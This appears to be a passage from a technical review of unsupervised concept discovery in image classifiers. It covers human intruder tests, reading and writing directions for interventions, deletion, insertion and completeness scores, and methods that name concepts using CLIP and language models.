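Written descriptions worked about as well as examples for most clusters, so people could usually put into words what they had recognised. For the least pure SeLa clusters, descriptions did better, at 84.2% against 71.8% for examples. Annotators given a phrase such as "low quality photo" know what to look for, but they may not see what ten blurry pictures of different things have in common. For the least pure MoCo clusters, examples did better, at 89.8% against 78.3% for descriptions, so some of these clusters' common features were easier to see than to describe.

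Even ImageNet's own class names scored 95.6%, below the 99.0% for examples, perhaps because some people don't know that an "admiral" is a butterfly. Automatic captions scored close to the written descriptions. The researchers report no separate description scores for images from the nearest cluster, so it is unclear how well words distinguish similar clusters.

### Intruders and one-word names

The best-known user tests of unsupervised concepts come from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ACE (automated concept-based explanation). ACE takes 50 images of one class and segments each three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects as well as parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to full image size, runs it through the network, and groups the activations into 25 clusters with k-means. It keeps the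 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre and discards clusters that are small or come from only a few images. Finally, it computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, as Kim and colleagues did for concepts chosen by hand.

About 30 people tried to find the odd one out among six images, five of which showed the same concept. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by people, compared with 17% for guessing. In another test, they preferred four segments of one concept to four random segments of the same class 95.6% of the time. When they then described the chosen segments in one word, on average about 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one set of images, 19 people wrote "person" or "human" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so people can easily recognise a pattern but still disagree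 about which concept it is.

ACE's filtering makes the intruder test easier because it removes the segments that fit a cluster least well. The test also doesn't detect duplicate concepts. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts. Each would probably pass the test with unrelated images as intruders, but people might fail to tell the three apart, much as with Laina and colleagues' neighbouring clusters.

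In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) used similar tests on channels that respond to unrelated things, such as one in Inception V3 that was highly active for both apples and sports fields. They took the 100 images that activated a channel most and grouped them by the activations of the whole layer, merging groups until they were further apart than a set distance. The number of groups left was the number of clusters they used for k-means. They removed outliers and clusters with fewer than five images, then turned each remaining cluster into a concept vector as Graziani and colleagues did. The apples and sports fields separated cleanly. For a channel that responded to underwater scenes, the distance setting determined whether scuba divers counted as a separate concept.

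Eight participants, three of them experts, found every intruder and agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. Each result is based on only 32 answers to four questions, and the concepts came from the first eight channels of one layer. The only disagreement over a label was from someone who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy", but agreeing with a label is easier than thinking of one. O'Mahony and colleagues chose the channels by position and the images at random to avoid picking favourable cases, so the results are useful as a small pilot study.

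### Harder tasks for the judges

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use harder tasks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) takes the intruder from a different concept in the same class, so participants can't find it by recognising the class. Splitting concepts into narrower ones made the intruder slightly easier to find, but the improvement was significant only for non-experts.

Even a correct answer can be ambiguous. In a sample question from the 72-participant study in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so someone could choose it for either reason. The study therefore also asks people to name concepts in one or two words.

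In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people rated how consistently a set of images showed one feature. Its concepts received significantly higher ratings than those of two earlier methods. These ratings are subjective, but another task in the same study had a correct answer. Participants chose which of four regions in an image matched the concept, or said that none did. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants received three hints about an unnamed visual element and marked where it was most pronounced in an image.

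Testing concepts with human judges takes time. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked people to explain what a sparse autoencoder entry responded to and then predict its strength in 16 parts of each of ten images. It tested only two entries, one for bare branches and one for water, because these took participants 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 6,700 hours to test the 32,000 directions that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2.

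Researchers therefore look for automatic scores that agree with people. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests one such score by asking three annotators which of two image grids looks more focused on one thing. Each grid holds the 16 images that most strongly activate an entry, so agreement on this task doesn't establish that the score works for weaker activations.

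### Labels or judges

Laina and colleagues object to label matching mainly because it can't recognise concepts outside the label set. Their clusters included separate groups for indoor and beach volleyball, which ImageNet doesn't distinguish, and matching would probably have called both "volleyball". Bau and colleagues' answer is to add more labels, but someone has to think of the missing ones, which unsupervised discovery is supposed to make unnecessary. Fixed labels do allow researchers to score thousands of directions and compare networks on the same scale, which would be very expensive with human judges.

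Human judges may approve of a concept that the network ignores. ACE found asphalt in pictures of police vans, which people would recognise at once, but its TCAV score indicated that it was unimportant to the network's prediction. A common and fair reply is that recognition was never meant to measure whether the network uses a concept, and Ghorbani and colleagues compute importance separately. The criticism also applies to label matching, since a direction that tracks asphalt could overlap perfectly with annotated asphalt even if the network didn't use asphalt in its prediction.

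Both approaches could also reject a concept that the network uses but people can't recognise. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that some of ACE's incoherent clusters may contain segments that the network treats as similar but people don't. They report that no incoherent cluster was among the five most important concepts in any of the 100 classes they studied. This is mildly reassuring, but a mixed group of segments also tends to give an unreliable concept vector, so a low importance score doesn't rule out a real but unfamiliar concept. An analyst looking for unfamiliar concepts should therefore measure a candidate's effect on the network's output before discarding it.

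## Interventions that test whether the model uses a concept

An accurate probe shows only that a layer's activations contain information about a concept. For example, evening light changes many colours, so a linear SVM could separate morning from evening photographs almost perfectly even if no later layer used the difference. To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

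An intervention needs a direction along which to change the activations, and the SVM's own direction is often the wrong one.

### Reading and writing directions

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) distinguishes two directions for each concept. The decoding (or reading) direction is used to recover how strongly the concept is present. When more of the concept is present, the activations move along the encoding (or writing) direction.

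The two differ when something else affects the same features. Suppose a watermark of strength α raises only the first of two features, while brightness β raises both equally. The activations are

x = α(1, 0) + β(1, 1) = (α + β, β)

The watermark's writing direction is (1, 0). The first feature alone doesn't reliably indicate the watermark, because bright photographs also score highly on it. Subtracting the second feature cancels the brightness and leaves α, so the reading direction is (1, −1), 45 degrees from the writing direction. The second feature gets a weight of −1 even though the watermark doesn't affect it. If brightness varies widely, an SVM with a high C will also learn this reading direction, because it gives the widest gap between watermarked and clean photographs.

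A photograph with α = 2 and β = 3 has activations (5, 3), which would be (3, 3) without the watermark. Removing the component along the SVM's direction gives (4, 4). The SVM's reading falls to zero, as it would without the watermark, but the first feature falls only from 5 to 4, so a later layer that uses it still receives half of the watermark's effect. The second feature also rises from 3 to 4, as if the photograph had become brighter. If brightness raised the first feature three times as much as the second, removing the component along the SVM's direction would leave 90% of the watermark's effect on the first feature.

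Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure has the same problem when the direction comes from a classifier. Along (1, −1), the sensitivity is −1 for a class score equal to the second feature, which doesn't depend on the watermark, and zero for a score equal to the sum of both features, which rises with the watermark.

A researcher who has a reading z = w · x for each input can estimate the writing direction as

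ŝ = cov(x, z) / var(z)

This estimate is the slope of each feature against the reading. In the example, z = α, and if the watermark is unrelated to brightness, the slopes are 1 and 0, the correct direction. A simpler estimate subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. An SVM with a very small C returns the same direction when the groups are of equal size, so the choice of C can determine whether an SVM's direction is closer to the reading direction or the writing direction. Both estimates fail if watermarked photographs also tend to be brighter, because they include some brightness.

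### Learning both directions without labels

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the two directions together. They find the reading directions with what they call directional clustering, an extended version of their 2023 search, in which each image patch should activate only a few detectors. The new version no longer requires the directions to be at right angles, and it penalises detectors that respond almost everywhere.

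The method estimates each writing direction with the covariance formula, using only patches where the detector finds the concept. This restriction matters when concepts rarely appear together. For example, patches that show a car rarely show a tree, so a writing direction for "car" estimated from all patches would include some "not tree". One version of the method also pushes each reading direction to be perpendicular to the other concepts' writing directions, so that adding a tree doesn't change the reading for "car".

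The last part adapts the loss from their 2024 method, which makes the network's prediction uncertain once the detected concepts are removed. The new version instead moves every patch to a point where all the detectors are exactly at their thresholds. Each patch can take the shortest route there or move only along the writing directions.

The method recovered the true writing directions almost perfectly on artificial data that followed its assumptions. The data contained three concepts and two distractors, such as brightness in the example above. Without the perpendicularity loss, the error in the estimated concept strengths rose from 0.06 to 0.31.

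In a real network nobody knows the true writing directions, so the researchers checked their estimates with activation maximisation. They started with images in which a detector had detected its concept, repeatedly changed the pixels to increase the detector's output, and fitted a line to the path of the activations. In two networks, about 90% of the estimated writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this line. This is good agreement, since unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. But a cosine of 0.7 still allows an error of about 45 degrees, as large as the angle between the reading and writing directions in the watermark example. The optimisation may also increase the output through pixel patterns that don't occur in photographs.

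### Influence on the output

Doumanoglou and colleagues measured influence by adding a fixed amount of each writing direction to the activations and recording how consistently each class's probability rose or fell. For ResNet18 with 512 directions, the version that edits along the writing directions matched 269 distinct labels in the Broden annotations, compared with 204 for the original channels and 63 for principal components. Its average influence was lower, at 0.63, compared with 0.69 for the channels and 0.74 for principal components. Across five networks, the method generally ranked last for influence, often by a small margin, except on VGG16.

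The researchers suggest that a direction mixing several concepts affects many classes, while a specific concept affects few. This is plausible because the score averages over all classes. The score also ignores the size of each change, so a direction that barely affects every class can score higher than one that strongly affects a single class.

They also counted the directions that influenced at least one class significantly more than random directions, which they generated by shuffling the labels.

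| Network | Directions | No link to the classifier | Shortest-route edit | Edit along writing directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 448 | 291 | 264 | 304 |
| EfficientNet | 1,120 | 93 | 107 | 673 |
| ResNet50 | 1,792 | 370 | 393 | 1,353 |

When the search did not use the classifier, only 8% of EfficientNet's directions had a significant effect on any class, even though the detectors matched their labels with an average precision of 0.74. The share rose to 60% with edits along the writing directions, but ResNet18 gained little. For two of the three networks, a search based on features alone returned mostly concepts with no demonstrated effect.

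### Correcting a chess classifier

An edit that sets a concept to a chosen level t uses both directions. If the writing direction s is scaled so that w · s = 1, the new activation is

x′ = x + (t − w · x)s

The intervention moves the activation along the writing direction, and the reading direction determines how far. For the watermarked photograph, t = 0 gives (5, 3) − 2(1, 0) = (3, 3), the correct result.

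Doumanoglou and colleagues applied such edits to a picture that ResNet18 classified as a driveway with 69% confidence. Replacing "road" with "building" in the activations changed the prediction to an apartment building, with 22% confidence. Replacing the building with "airplane" changed it to a runway, with 57% confidence. These changes make sense, but they come from a single chosen picture.

They tested correction more strictly on a small network they trained to recognise bishops, knights and rooks. Half of the rook images in the training set had the word "rook" in the top left corner. The network was 93% accurate on clean test images, but when the researchers added the word to every test image, it classified them all as rooks and its accuracy fell to 34%.

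The method found the watermark without labels when the researchers set the number of directions to six. One detector overlapped with the watermark at an IoU of 0.85, and its writing direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with one computed from labels. Wherever the detector found the watermark, the researchers reset the reading to its average for patches without the watermark. Accuracy on the watermarked images rose by 31 points, while accuracy on clean images stayed about the same.

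Moving along the reading direction instead brought no improvement, as expected from the two-feature example. Nine of ten random directions also failed to improve the result, and the tenth improved it by 15 points. This is unusually clear evidence that the choice of direction matters, but the experiment was small. The layer had only 16 channels and the test set about 63 images, so 31 points is about 20 images. The number of directions was also the most important setting to tune, and someone who didn't know about the watermark might not have chosen six.

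The same edit would work with the SVM in the assembled pipeline. An analyst could use the decision values as readings, estimate the writing direction from images on the positive side, move those images to the negative side's average decision value, and record the change in each class score.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Testing a whole set of concepts usually involves removing them one after another. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, rank the concepts by importance, delete the most important first, and measure the network's accuracy after each deletion. If a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and aₖ the accuracy after k of r deletions, the deletion score is

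(1/(r + 1)) Σₖ (a₀ − aₖ)

Suppose deleting four concepts in order lowers the accuracy from 100% to 40%, 20%, 10% and 0%. The drops from 100% are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so the score is 3.3/5 = 0.66. Deleting the same concepts in a worse order might lower the accuracy to 95%, 90%, 60% and 0%, for a score of 0.31. The score therefore depends on the ranking as well as the concepts.

The insertion score instead starts with blank activations, adds the concepts in order of importance, and measures the area under the accuracy curve, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

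Deletion and insertion scores can disagree when concepts are redundant. If a network can recognise a zebra by either its stripes or its mane, deleting the stripes may not change its accuracy, even though inserting the stripes alone would restore the prediction. A deletion curve that starts flat therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the first concept deleted.

### Completeness and concept subspaces

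Completeness is the share of the network's output that a set of concepts accounts for. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, define it for the last layer of features, where a class score is a weighted sum of the averaged activations plus a constant. Each concept is a subspace. The method splits the activation vector φ into one part for each concept and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. If w holds the class's weights, then

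w · φ = w · φ¹ + w · φ² + … + w · φ^⊥

Each term is one concept's contribution to the score. Suppose w = (2, 1, 2), φ = (1, 2, 1), and two concepts cover the first two features, one each. Each concept contributes 2 and the remainder contributes 2, for a total score of 6.

This sum is exact for any set of independent subspaces, because the remainder contains whatever the concepts miss. The completeness score, 1 − |w^⊥|²/|w|², is more informative, where w^⊥ is the part of the weights outside the concepts. In the example it is 1 − 4/9 ≈ 0.56. The score also depends on how many dimensions the concepts cover. In a layer with 2,048 channels, a random subspace of 1,024 dimensions would score about 0.5 on average. A comparison based only on the number of concepts therefore favours subspaces over single directions.

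Vielhaben and colleagues find the subspaces with sparse subspace clustering. They take the activation vectors at many image positions and express each one as a combination of as few of the others as possible. These combinations tend to consist of vectors from the same subspace, so they supply the similarities for spectral clustering. The similarities don't depend directly on distance. For example, (1, 0) and (10, 0) lie on the same line through the origin, even though they are farther apart than (1, 0) and (0, 1), which do not. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions within each cluster.

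Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two of the resulting subspaces overlap. But the split into concepts is unique only if all the subspaces are jointly linearly independent. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane meet only at the origin, yet the same point can be split among them in many ways.

For a picture of a police van, the method returned concepts that seemed to show windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most to the score. The researchers added concepts until the completeness score reached 0.5, so the concepts accounted for only half of the squared length of the class's weights.

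They tested faithfulness on ten ImageNet classes by removing the image regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant, and filling the gaps from the surrounding picture. Because concepts differ in size, they plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. The two methods that required concepts to be orthogonal found only one relevant concept, and their accuracy curves flattened once it was removed. Among the other methods, accuracy fell most steeply with sparse subspace clustering, ahead of k-means and Ghorbani and colleagues' ACE.

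However, a steeper fall isn't always better. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a method could get the steepest fall by treating the whole object as one concept, which would show no more than an ordinary heatmap does.

HU-MCD, a 2025 successor, keeps the completeness relation but uses a separate segmentation model to propose image regions, which is meant to make the concepts easier to understand.

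### Fitting the predictions as well as the activations

Bhusal and colleagues take the network's output into account in non-negative matrix factorisation. This technique approximates a table of activations A, which has one row per image crop, as UWᵀ, where U and W have no negative entries. Each column of W is a concept direction, and U holds the strength of each concept in each crop. ICE (2021) and CRAFT (2023) use the same kind of factorisation but fit UWᵀ only to A. A small error in the activations can still change the prediction if it lies along a direction the classifier is sensitive to.

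FACE therefore minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q)

where p and q are the network's class probabilities for the original and the reconstructed activations. The KL divergence measures how much q differs from p and is zero when they are the same. By a standard inequality, the probabilities differ by at most √(2KL) in total. The guarantee is loose in practice. At a KL divergence of 0.22, it still allows a third of the probability to move to other classes.

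The researchers used 25 concepts per class and only images the network classified correctly. The table shows their results for ResNet-34. Lower is better for KL, and higher is better for the other scores.

| Data set | Method | KL | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
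| COCO | ICE | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

FACE had the best score in every row group, and the differences could be large for individual classes. For trains in COCO, the network recognised 40% of the images from CRAFT's reconstructed activations and 100% from FACE's.

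Vielhaben and colleagues' warning seems to apply here. With 25 concepts, the highest possible deletion score is 25/26 ≈ 0.96, and the insertion score is about 0.98 if the first concept restores every prediction. FACE came close to both values on ImageNet and COCO. On COCO, it also scored 0.947 out of a maximum of 0.96 for how unevenly importance was spread across the concepts. The predictions for each class therefore seem to depend almost entirely on one concept. This could be a property of the network, or the method could have put the class's typical activation into a single concept.

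It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the KL term. In a separate test on ImageNet, Bhusal and colleagues varied λ and got a KL divergence of 0.302 for every value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. The divergence then rose, reaching 1.744 at 10⁵. The term has practically no weight at 10⁻²⁵, so it apparently had no effect at 10⁻⁵ either, the value they used when varying the number of concepts on ImageNet. The starting values of U and W mattered a great deal. For the golf class, the deletion score was 0.92 with a structured start and 0.39 with a random one. The choice of loss also had some effect, since replacing the KL term with a squared error on the class scores lowered ImageNet's deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824. Repeating the experiment with λ = 0 and the same starting values would help to settle this.

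### The "gray hair" case

Bhusal and colleagues trained a network to classify CelebA portraits as black hair, blond hair, gray hair or wearing a hat. For "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair, ICE's showed foreheads and FACE's showed facial features. The researchers conclude that the network relies on the face.

This could well be true. Gray hair is more common in older people, so wrinkles would help predict it, and a person might prefer CRAFT's answer only because it matches the name of the class. But the evidence consists of example patches and average scores, and on CelebA FACE and CRAFT had close deletion scores, 0.635 and 0.604. Recolouring the hair in some portraits while leaving the faces unchanged would test the claim directly. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied how well people understand FACE's concepts.

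### Unnatural edits

A common objection to all these tests is that deletion creates inputs or activations unlike anything in the training data. For example, covering a dog's head with a grey rectangle also adds a rectangle to the image. Deleting every concept in FACE leaves a vector of zeros, which no photograph is likely to produce. Accuracy may then fall because the input or activations are unusual, even if the network never used the concept.

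The best reply is to make the edits more natural. For this reason, Vielhaben and colleagues fill the gaps from the surroundings. They avoid insertion tests because a nearly empty picture would need far better filling. Doumanoglou and colleagues reset a concept to its average level across patches that lack it, instead of to zero. Researchers can also try several replacements, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the padding around aeroplanes. If the results agree, the strangeness of any one replacement is less likely to explain them.

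These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Fel and colleagues found that straight lines between DINOv2's activations leave the region that real data occupy, so even an edit along the correct writing direction might leave it too. Smaller edits are safer, but they show only how the network responds to small changes.

A large edit can also change the output regardless of its direction. If an activation vector has length 10, adding a vector of length 20 will probably ruin the prediction. The usual control is an edit of the same size in a random direction, and the chess experiment shows why this is useful. But this control can be too weak, because in a layer with hundreds of channels, a random direction may lie mostly where real activations hardly vary and may have little effect on later layers. Directions trained on shuffled labels are a stricter control because they come from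 real activations. An edit of the same size along another concept's writing direction would be stricter still.

### Complete sets that nobody understands

A set of concepts can account for all of the output even if a person would recognise none of them. The layer's own channels have a completeness score of 1, although many respond to unrelated things, and Schmalwasser and colleagues' random projections could reproduce a network's predictions. Completeness measures what a set leaves out, so human judges are still needed to test whether people recognise the concepts in it.

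Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately don't favour interpretable concepts in their search, because doing so might make the network look more understandable than it is. This seems right, provided that researchers report how much of the output the recognisable concepts explain. If ten concepts account for 80% of a class score but the four that people can recognise account for only 30%, then people understand 30% of the score.

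## Whether models can name the concepts found in them

A person who recognises a concept can usually name it, but looking through thousands of candidates would take too long. Models can supply the names instead, but saying that a model named a concept can mean three things. A separate model may have described the images that score highly on a candidate. Researchers may have used the network's own text encoder, if it has one as CLIP does, to compare its features directly with words. Or a language model may have taken one of its own activation vectors as input and described it.

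An image classifier produces no words, so a person or another model has to name its concepts. The name can describe the pictures accurately but misidentify what the classifier detects in them. A language model might be able to describe its own activations better than an outside model can, and researchers can test this by comparing the two models' descriptions.

### Captioning an SVM's direction

Jain and colleagues trained their SVMs on CLIP features, which also lets them caption the directions. They start with a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific ones, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". Let r and c be the CLIP embeddings of the generic caption and a specific one. The SVM's decision value is w · r + b for the first and w · c + b for the second, so the added detail changes it by w · (c − r). Dividing by the length of c − r gives the score

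w · (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

This is the rate at which the decision value changes as an embedding moves from the generic caption towards the specific one. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (1, 0).

| Caption | c | c − r | w · c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| B | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.2, −0.6) | 0 | −0.95 |
| C | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.04, 0.28) | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Positive decision values mean that the classifier is likely to be right, so B describes the images it tends to get wrong. Subtracting r alone would lower every caption's value by the same amount and leave the order unchanged. The division moves C ahead of A because C adds less detail, but a larger share of that detail lies along w.

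This also creates a weakness. A caption that only rephrases the generic one, such as "a picture of a person", has a tiny difference vector. Stretching that vector to length 1 can give the caption a high score because of a chance difference in wording.

A second weakness is that the SVM's direction is a reading direction. In the watermark and brightness example, the watermark's reading direction was (1, −1), because the SVM subtracts brightness. With w and the caption vectors scaled to length 1, a caption that adds only the watermark, (1, 0), would score 0.71. A caption that adds a stronger watermark and some darkness, (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1), would score 1. The highest-scoring caption would mention darkness, which isn't part of the concept.

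The rule nevertheless did well in the CIFAR-100 test with the missing beavers. It ranked the caption for the depleted kind first in 80% of the classes and in the top two in 95%, while guessing would put it in the top two 40% of the time. But the right caption was always one of five candidates. If "beaver" had been missing from the captions for aquatic mammals, the rule would have returned another animal.

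Jain and colleagues also have a method that doesn't need candidate captions. They rotate r towards −w and use an image generator that takes CLIP embeddings as input to produce pictures of increasingly hard cases. A person then has to work out what the pictures have in common.

### Words for CLIP's own directions

When CLIP is itself the model under study, its own text encoder can supply the names. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features. They named each dictionary entry by comparing its column in the decoder with the embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words and choosing the word with the highest cosine similarity. If only one entry is active, the autoencoder's output is a multiple of that entry's column, so the column resembles the embedding of an image that shows only that concept. Because the column is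 a writing direction, the problem with darkness doesn't arise in the same way.

The autoencoder's training doesn't involve words, so it is somewhat surprising that this naming works. The top images for one entry, named "asleep", showed sleeping animals of several species from four data sets. Rao and colleagues chose such examples from the entries with the highest similarities. For a fairer picture, they also sampled entries with high, intermediate and low similarity and asked people whether the top images had something in common and whether the name fitted. Both ratings were generally better than for CLIP's individual neurons, which an earlier method had named. Entries with low similarity were rated poorly, and some seemed to match nothing that people could recognise.

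### Why every candidate gets a name

A rule that picks the closest word from a list always returns a word, so even the entries that people found meaningless had names.

The best similarity can also be fairly high by chance. In a space of 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. But if the embeddings of 20,000 words pointed in independent random directions, the closest of them to any given candidate would typically have a similarity of about 0.18. Real word embeddings aren't independent, so an analyst would have to measure the chance level by matching random directions to words from the same list. A candidate should stay unnamed if its similarity to its best word is no higher than that level.

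Random names are also a useful control. *CFM* (2026) compares several naming methods, including Rao and colleagues', by asking a language model whether each of a method's ten top-ranked names for a photograph matches something in it. The same language model also judges ten names drawn at random from that method's list. This matters because a list full of common things, such as "person" and "table", would often be right about everyday photographs whichever names the method picked.

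Even a name that scores well above chance can be wrong, because CLIP makes mistakes. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that CLIP tends to detect concepts that are absent from an image and miss ones that are present. If CLIP associates snow with skis, for example, it might give the name "skis" to a direction that responds to snow.

### Borrowing CLIP's words for other networks

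Most vision networks have no text encoder, but their features can be translated into those of CLIP, which has one. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) ran ImageNet's training images through a network and through CLIP, then fitted a linear map, with an offset, from the network's features to CLIP's. The fitting uses no text, but the translated features can then be compared with phrases encoded by CLIP's text encoder. For the phrase "in a tree", the best-matching ImageNet classes were ones that often appear in trees, even though the network had never been trained on captions.

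The researchers tested the translation by labelling each image with the closest class name. Networks trained only on ImageNet did surprisingly well and sometimes beat CLIP, particularly at recognising colours. A linear map can't add much information, so the networks' features must already have contained most of what the task needed.

Moayeri and colleagues turned directions into words by using a linear map to translate vectors into CLIP's space, then passing them to a text generator based on GPT-2. They used the class weight vectors of three ImageNet classifiers, where the right answer is known. People judged that the text described the class in over 92% of cases. These vectors are probably among the easiest to name, since each class already has a name and the map was fitted on pictures of those classes. A discovered direction may have no such name. If CLIP doesn't represent the pattern,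 the best linear map will send that direction close to zero, and the words will describe whatever is left of it.

Someone applying this to an SVM trained on a network's own features should translate the writing direction, without the offset. The map converts changes in activations, and the SVM's weight vector w is a rule for reading activations, not a change in them.

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, start from images instead of vectors. Their method, FALCON, comes closest to naming the output of the assembled pipeline, because it uses Grad-CAM to decide which part of each picture to describe. It has four steps:

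1. Find the images that most activate a feature and crop each to the brightest region of its Grad-CAM heatmap.
2. Use CLIP to find the five best-matching captions for each crop in a collection of 400 million.
3. Score every noun, verb, adjective and noun phrase in those captions.
4. Remove words that also describe similar images with low activation.

A word's score for one crop is the highest similarity among the crop's captions that contain the word, or zero if none do. Its overall score is the average over all the crops. If "shaggy" appears in captions with similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 for one crop, in a caption with a similarity of 0.33 for another, and in no captions for a third, its overall score is (0.30 + 0.33 + 0)/3 = 0.21.

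The last step removes words that are true but uninformative. One feature responded to komondors, dogs with long white cords of hair, and the top words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30). The researchers looked for images that resembled the komondors in every other feature but had a low value for this one. Those images also showed white dogs, so FALCON dropped both words and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The same comparison would work for an SVM, using images with low decision values but otherwise similar features.

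Online workers looked at the images and marked each word as relevant or not. By their judgments, FALCON's top five words had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84. These figures cover only the features FALCON could annotate. Kalibhat and colleagues estimate that individual features explain less than 20% of the feature space in the networks they studied. Many of the other features had too few strongly activating images, or images with nothing obvious in common. One feature responded to both mushrooms and water towers. Images that strongly activated two features at once had much more in common, which is another reason to name directions instead of single channels.

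### Open-ended descriptions

Even a collection of 400 million captions limits the words available for naming a concept. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) instead arrange the images that a neuron responds to most strongly in a grid and ask GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, what they have in common. GPT-4V can answer with a phrase that nobody has listed in advance.

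GPT-4V can also decline to answer, which a nearest-word rule can't. The researchers noticed that it tended to do this when the images had no single identifiable concept in common, so they first reduce the top images to the subset most alike according to CLIP. This makes an answer more likely, but it removes a useful warning that the neuron may respond to more than one concept. For a neuron that responds to apples and sports fields, the filter might keep only the apples, and the name "apple" would then leave out the sports fields.

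Hoang and colleagues check each name on new images. For "golden retriever", a language model lists alternatives in the same category, such as "pembroke", and an image generator makes pictures of both. The score is the share of pairs in which the golden retriever activates the neuron more than the alternative. If three golden retrievers have activations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two pembrokes have 0.5 and 0.2, the golden retriever has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the score is 0.83. A neuron that responds to all dogs would score about 0.5, even though "golden retriever" might have looked like a perfect name for its top images.

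*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trains the vision-language model that writes the descriptions. The model writes several descriptions of each unlabelled image, and CLIP scores how well each description distinguishes its image from the others in a batch. The score is the logarithm of the image's share of the description's total match across the batch. In a batch of three, a description such as "a bird" that fits all three images equally scores log(1/3) = −1.10. If "a hooked red beak" fits its own image eight times as well as each of the others, it scores log(8/10) = −0.22. The researchers then train the model to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions and repeat the process for ten rounds.

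They turned the resulting descriptions into a list of concepts, represented each image by its CLIP similarity to every concept, and trained a simple classifier on these similarities. Across eight data sets, its accuracy averaged 7.37 percentage points above that of the best of four earlier methods on each data set. Ten volunteers who compared descriptions of 39 images also preferred the new ones to those of the untrained model 96% of the time. Their judgment is useful because CLIP similarities both guided the training and served as the classifier's inputs, so some of the accuracy gain may come from phrases that suit CLIP better than they suit people.

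In photographs of skin lesions, coloured calibration patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. The trained model described them as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being given any information about them. The researchers used labels for the patches, however, when choosing which groups of concepts to filter on. After they removed the matching images and retrained the classifier, adding a patch to a correctly classified malignant lesion caused an error 59.9% of the time, down from 74.9%.

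*S²COPE* finds names for what distinguishes pictures, but these names need not correspond to directions in a classifier. They could still serve as the candidate captions for Jain and colleagues' rule, so nobody would have to think of "beaver" in advance.

### Choosing the names first

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order and fixes the names before looking for directions. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for cats. To estimate where in an image each phrase applies, the researchers draw a small red circle at one position, use CLIP to measure the similarity between the marked image and the phrase, and repeat this over a grid of positions.

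These similarities form a table S, with one row per image position and one column per phrase. The methods that factorise activations as UWᵀ learn both the concept strengths U and the directions W. Akash and colleagues put S in place of U and learn only W, by minimising

½‖A − SWᵀ‖²

with no negative entries in W. Each column of W then has a name from the start. To explain a new image, they keep W fixed and calculate the strengths that best reconstruct the network's activations, so CLIP is no longer involved.

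The table compares the method with FACE, which adjusts its factors to fit the network's predictions, and with a version that learns the strengths instead of taking them from CLIP.

| Data | Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 500 classes | Names fixed first | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| ImageNet, 500 classes | Learned strengths | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| ImageNet, 500 classes | FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
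| Places365, 364 classes | Names fixed first | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| Places365, 364 classes | FACE | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| Retinal photographs | Names fixed first | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| Retinal photographs | FACE | 0.980 | 0.863 |

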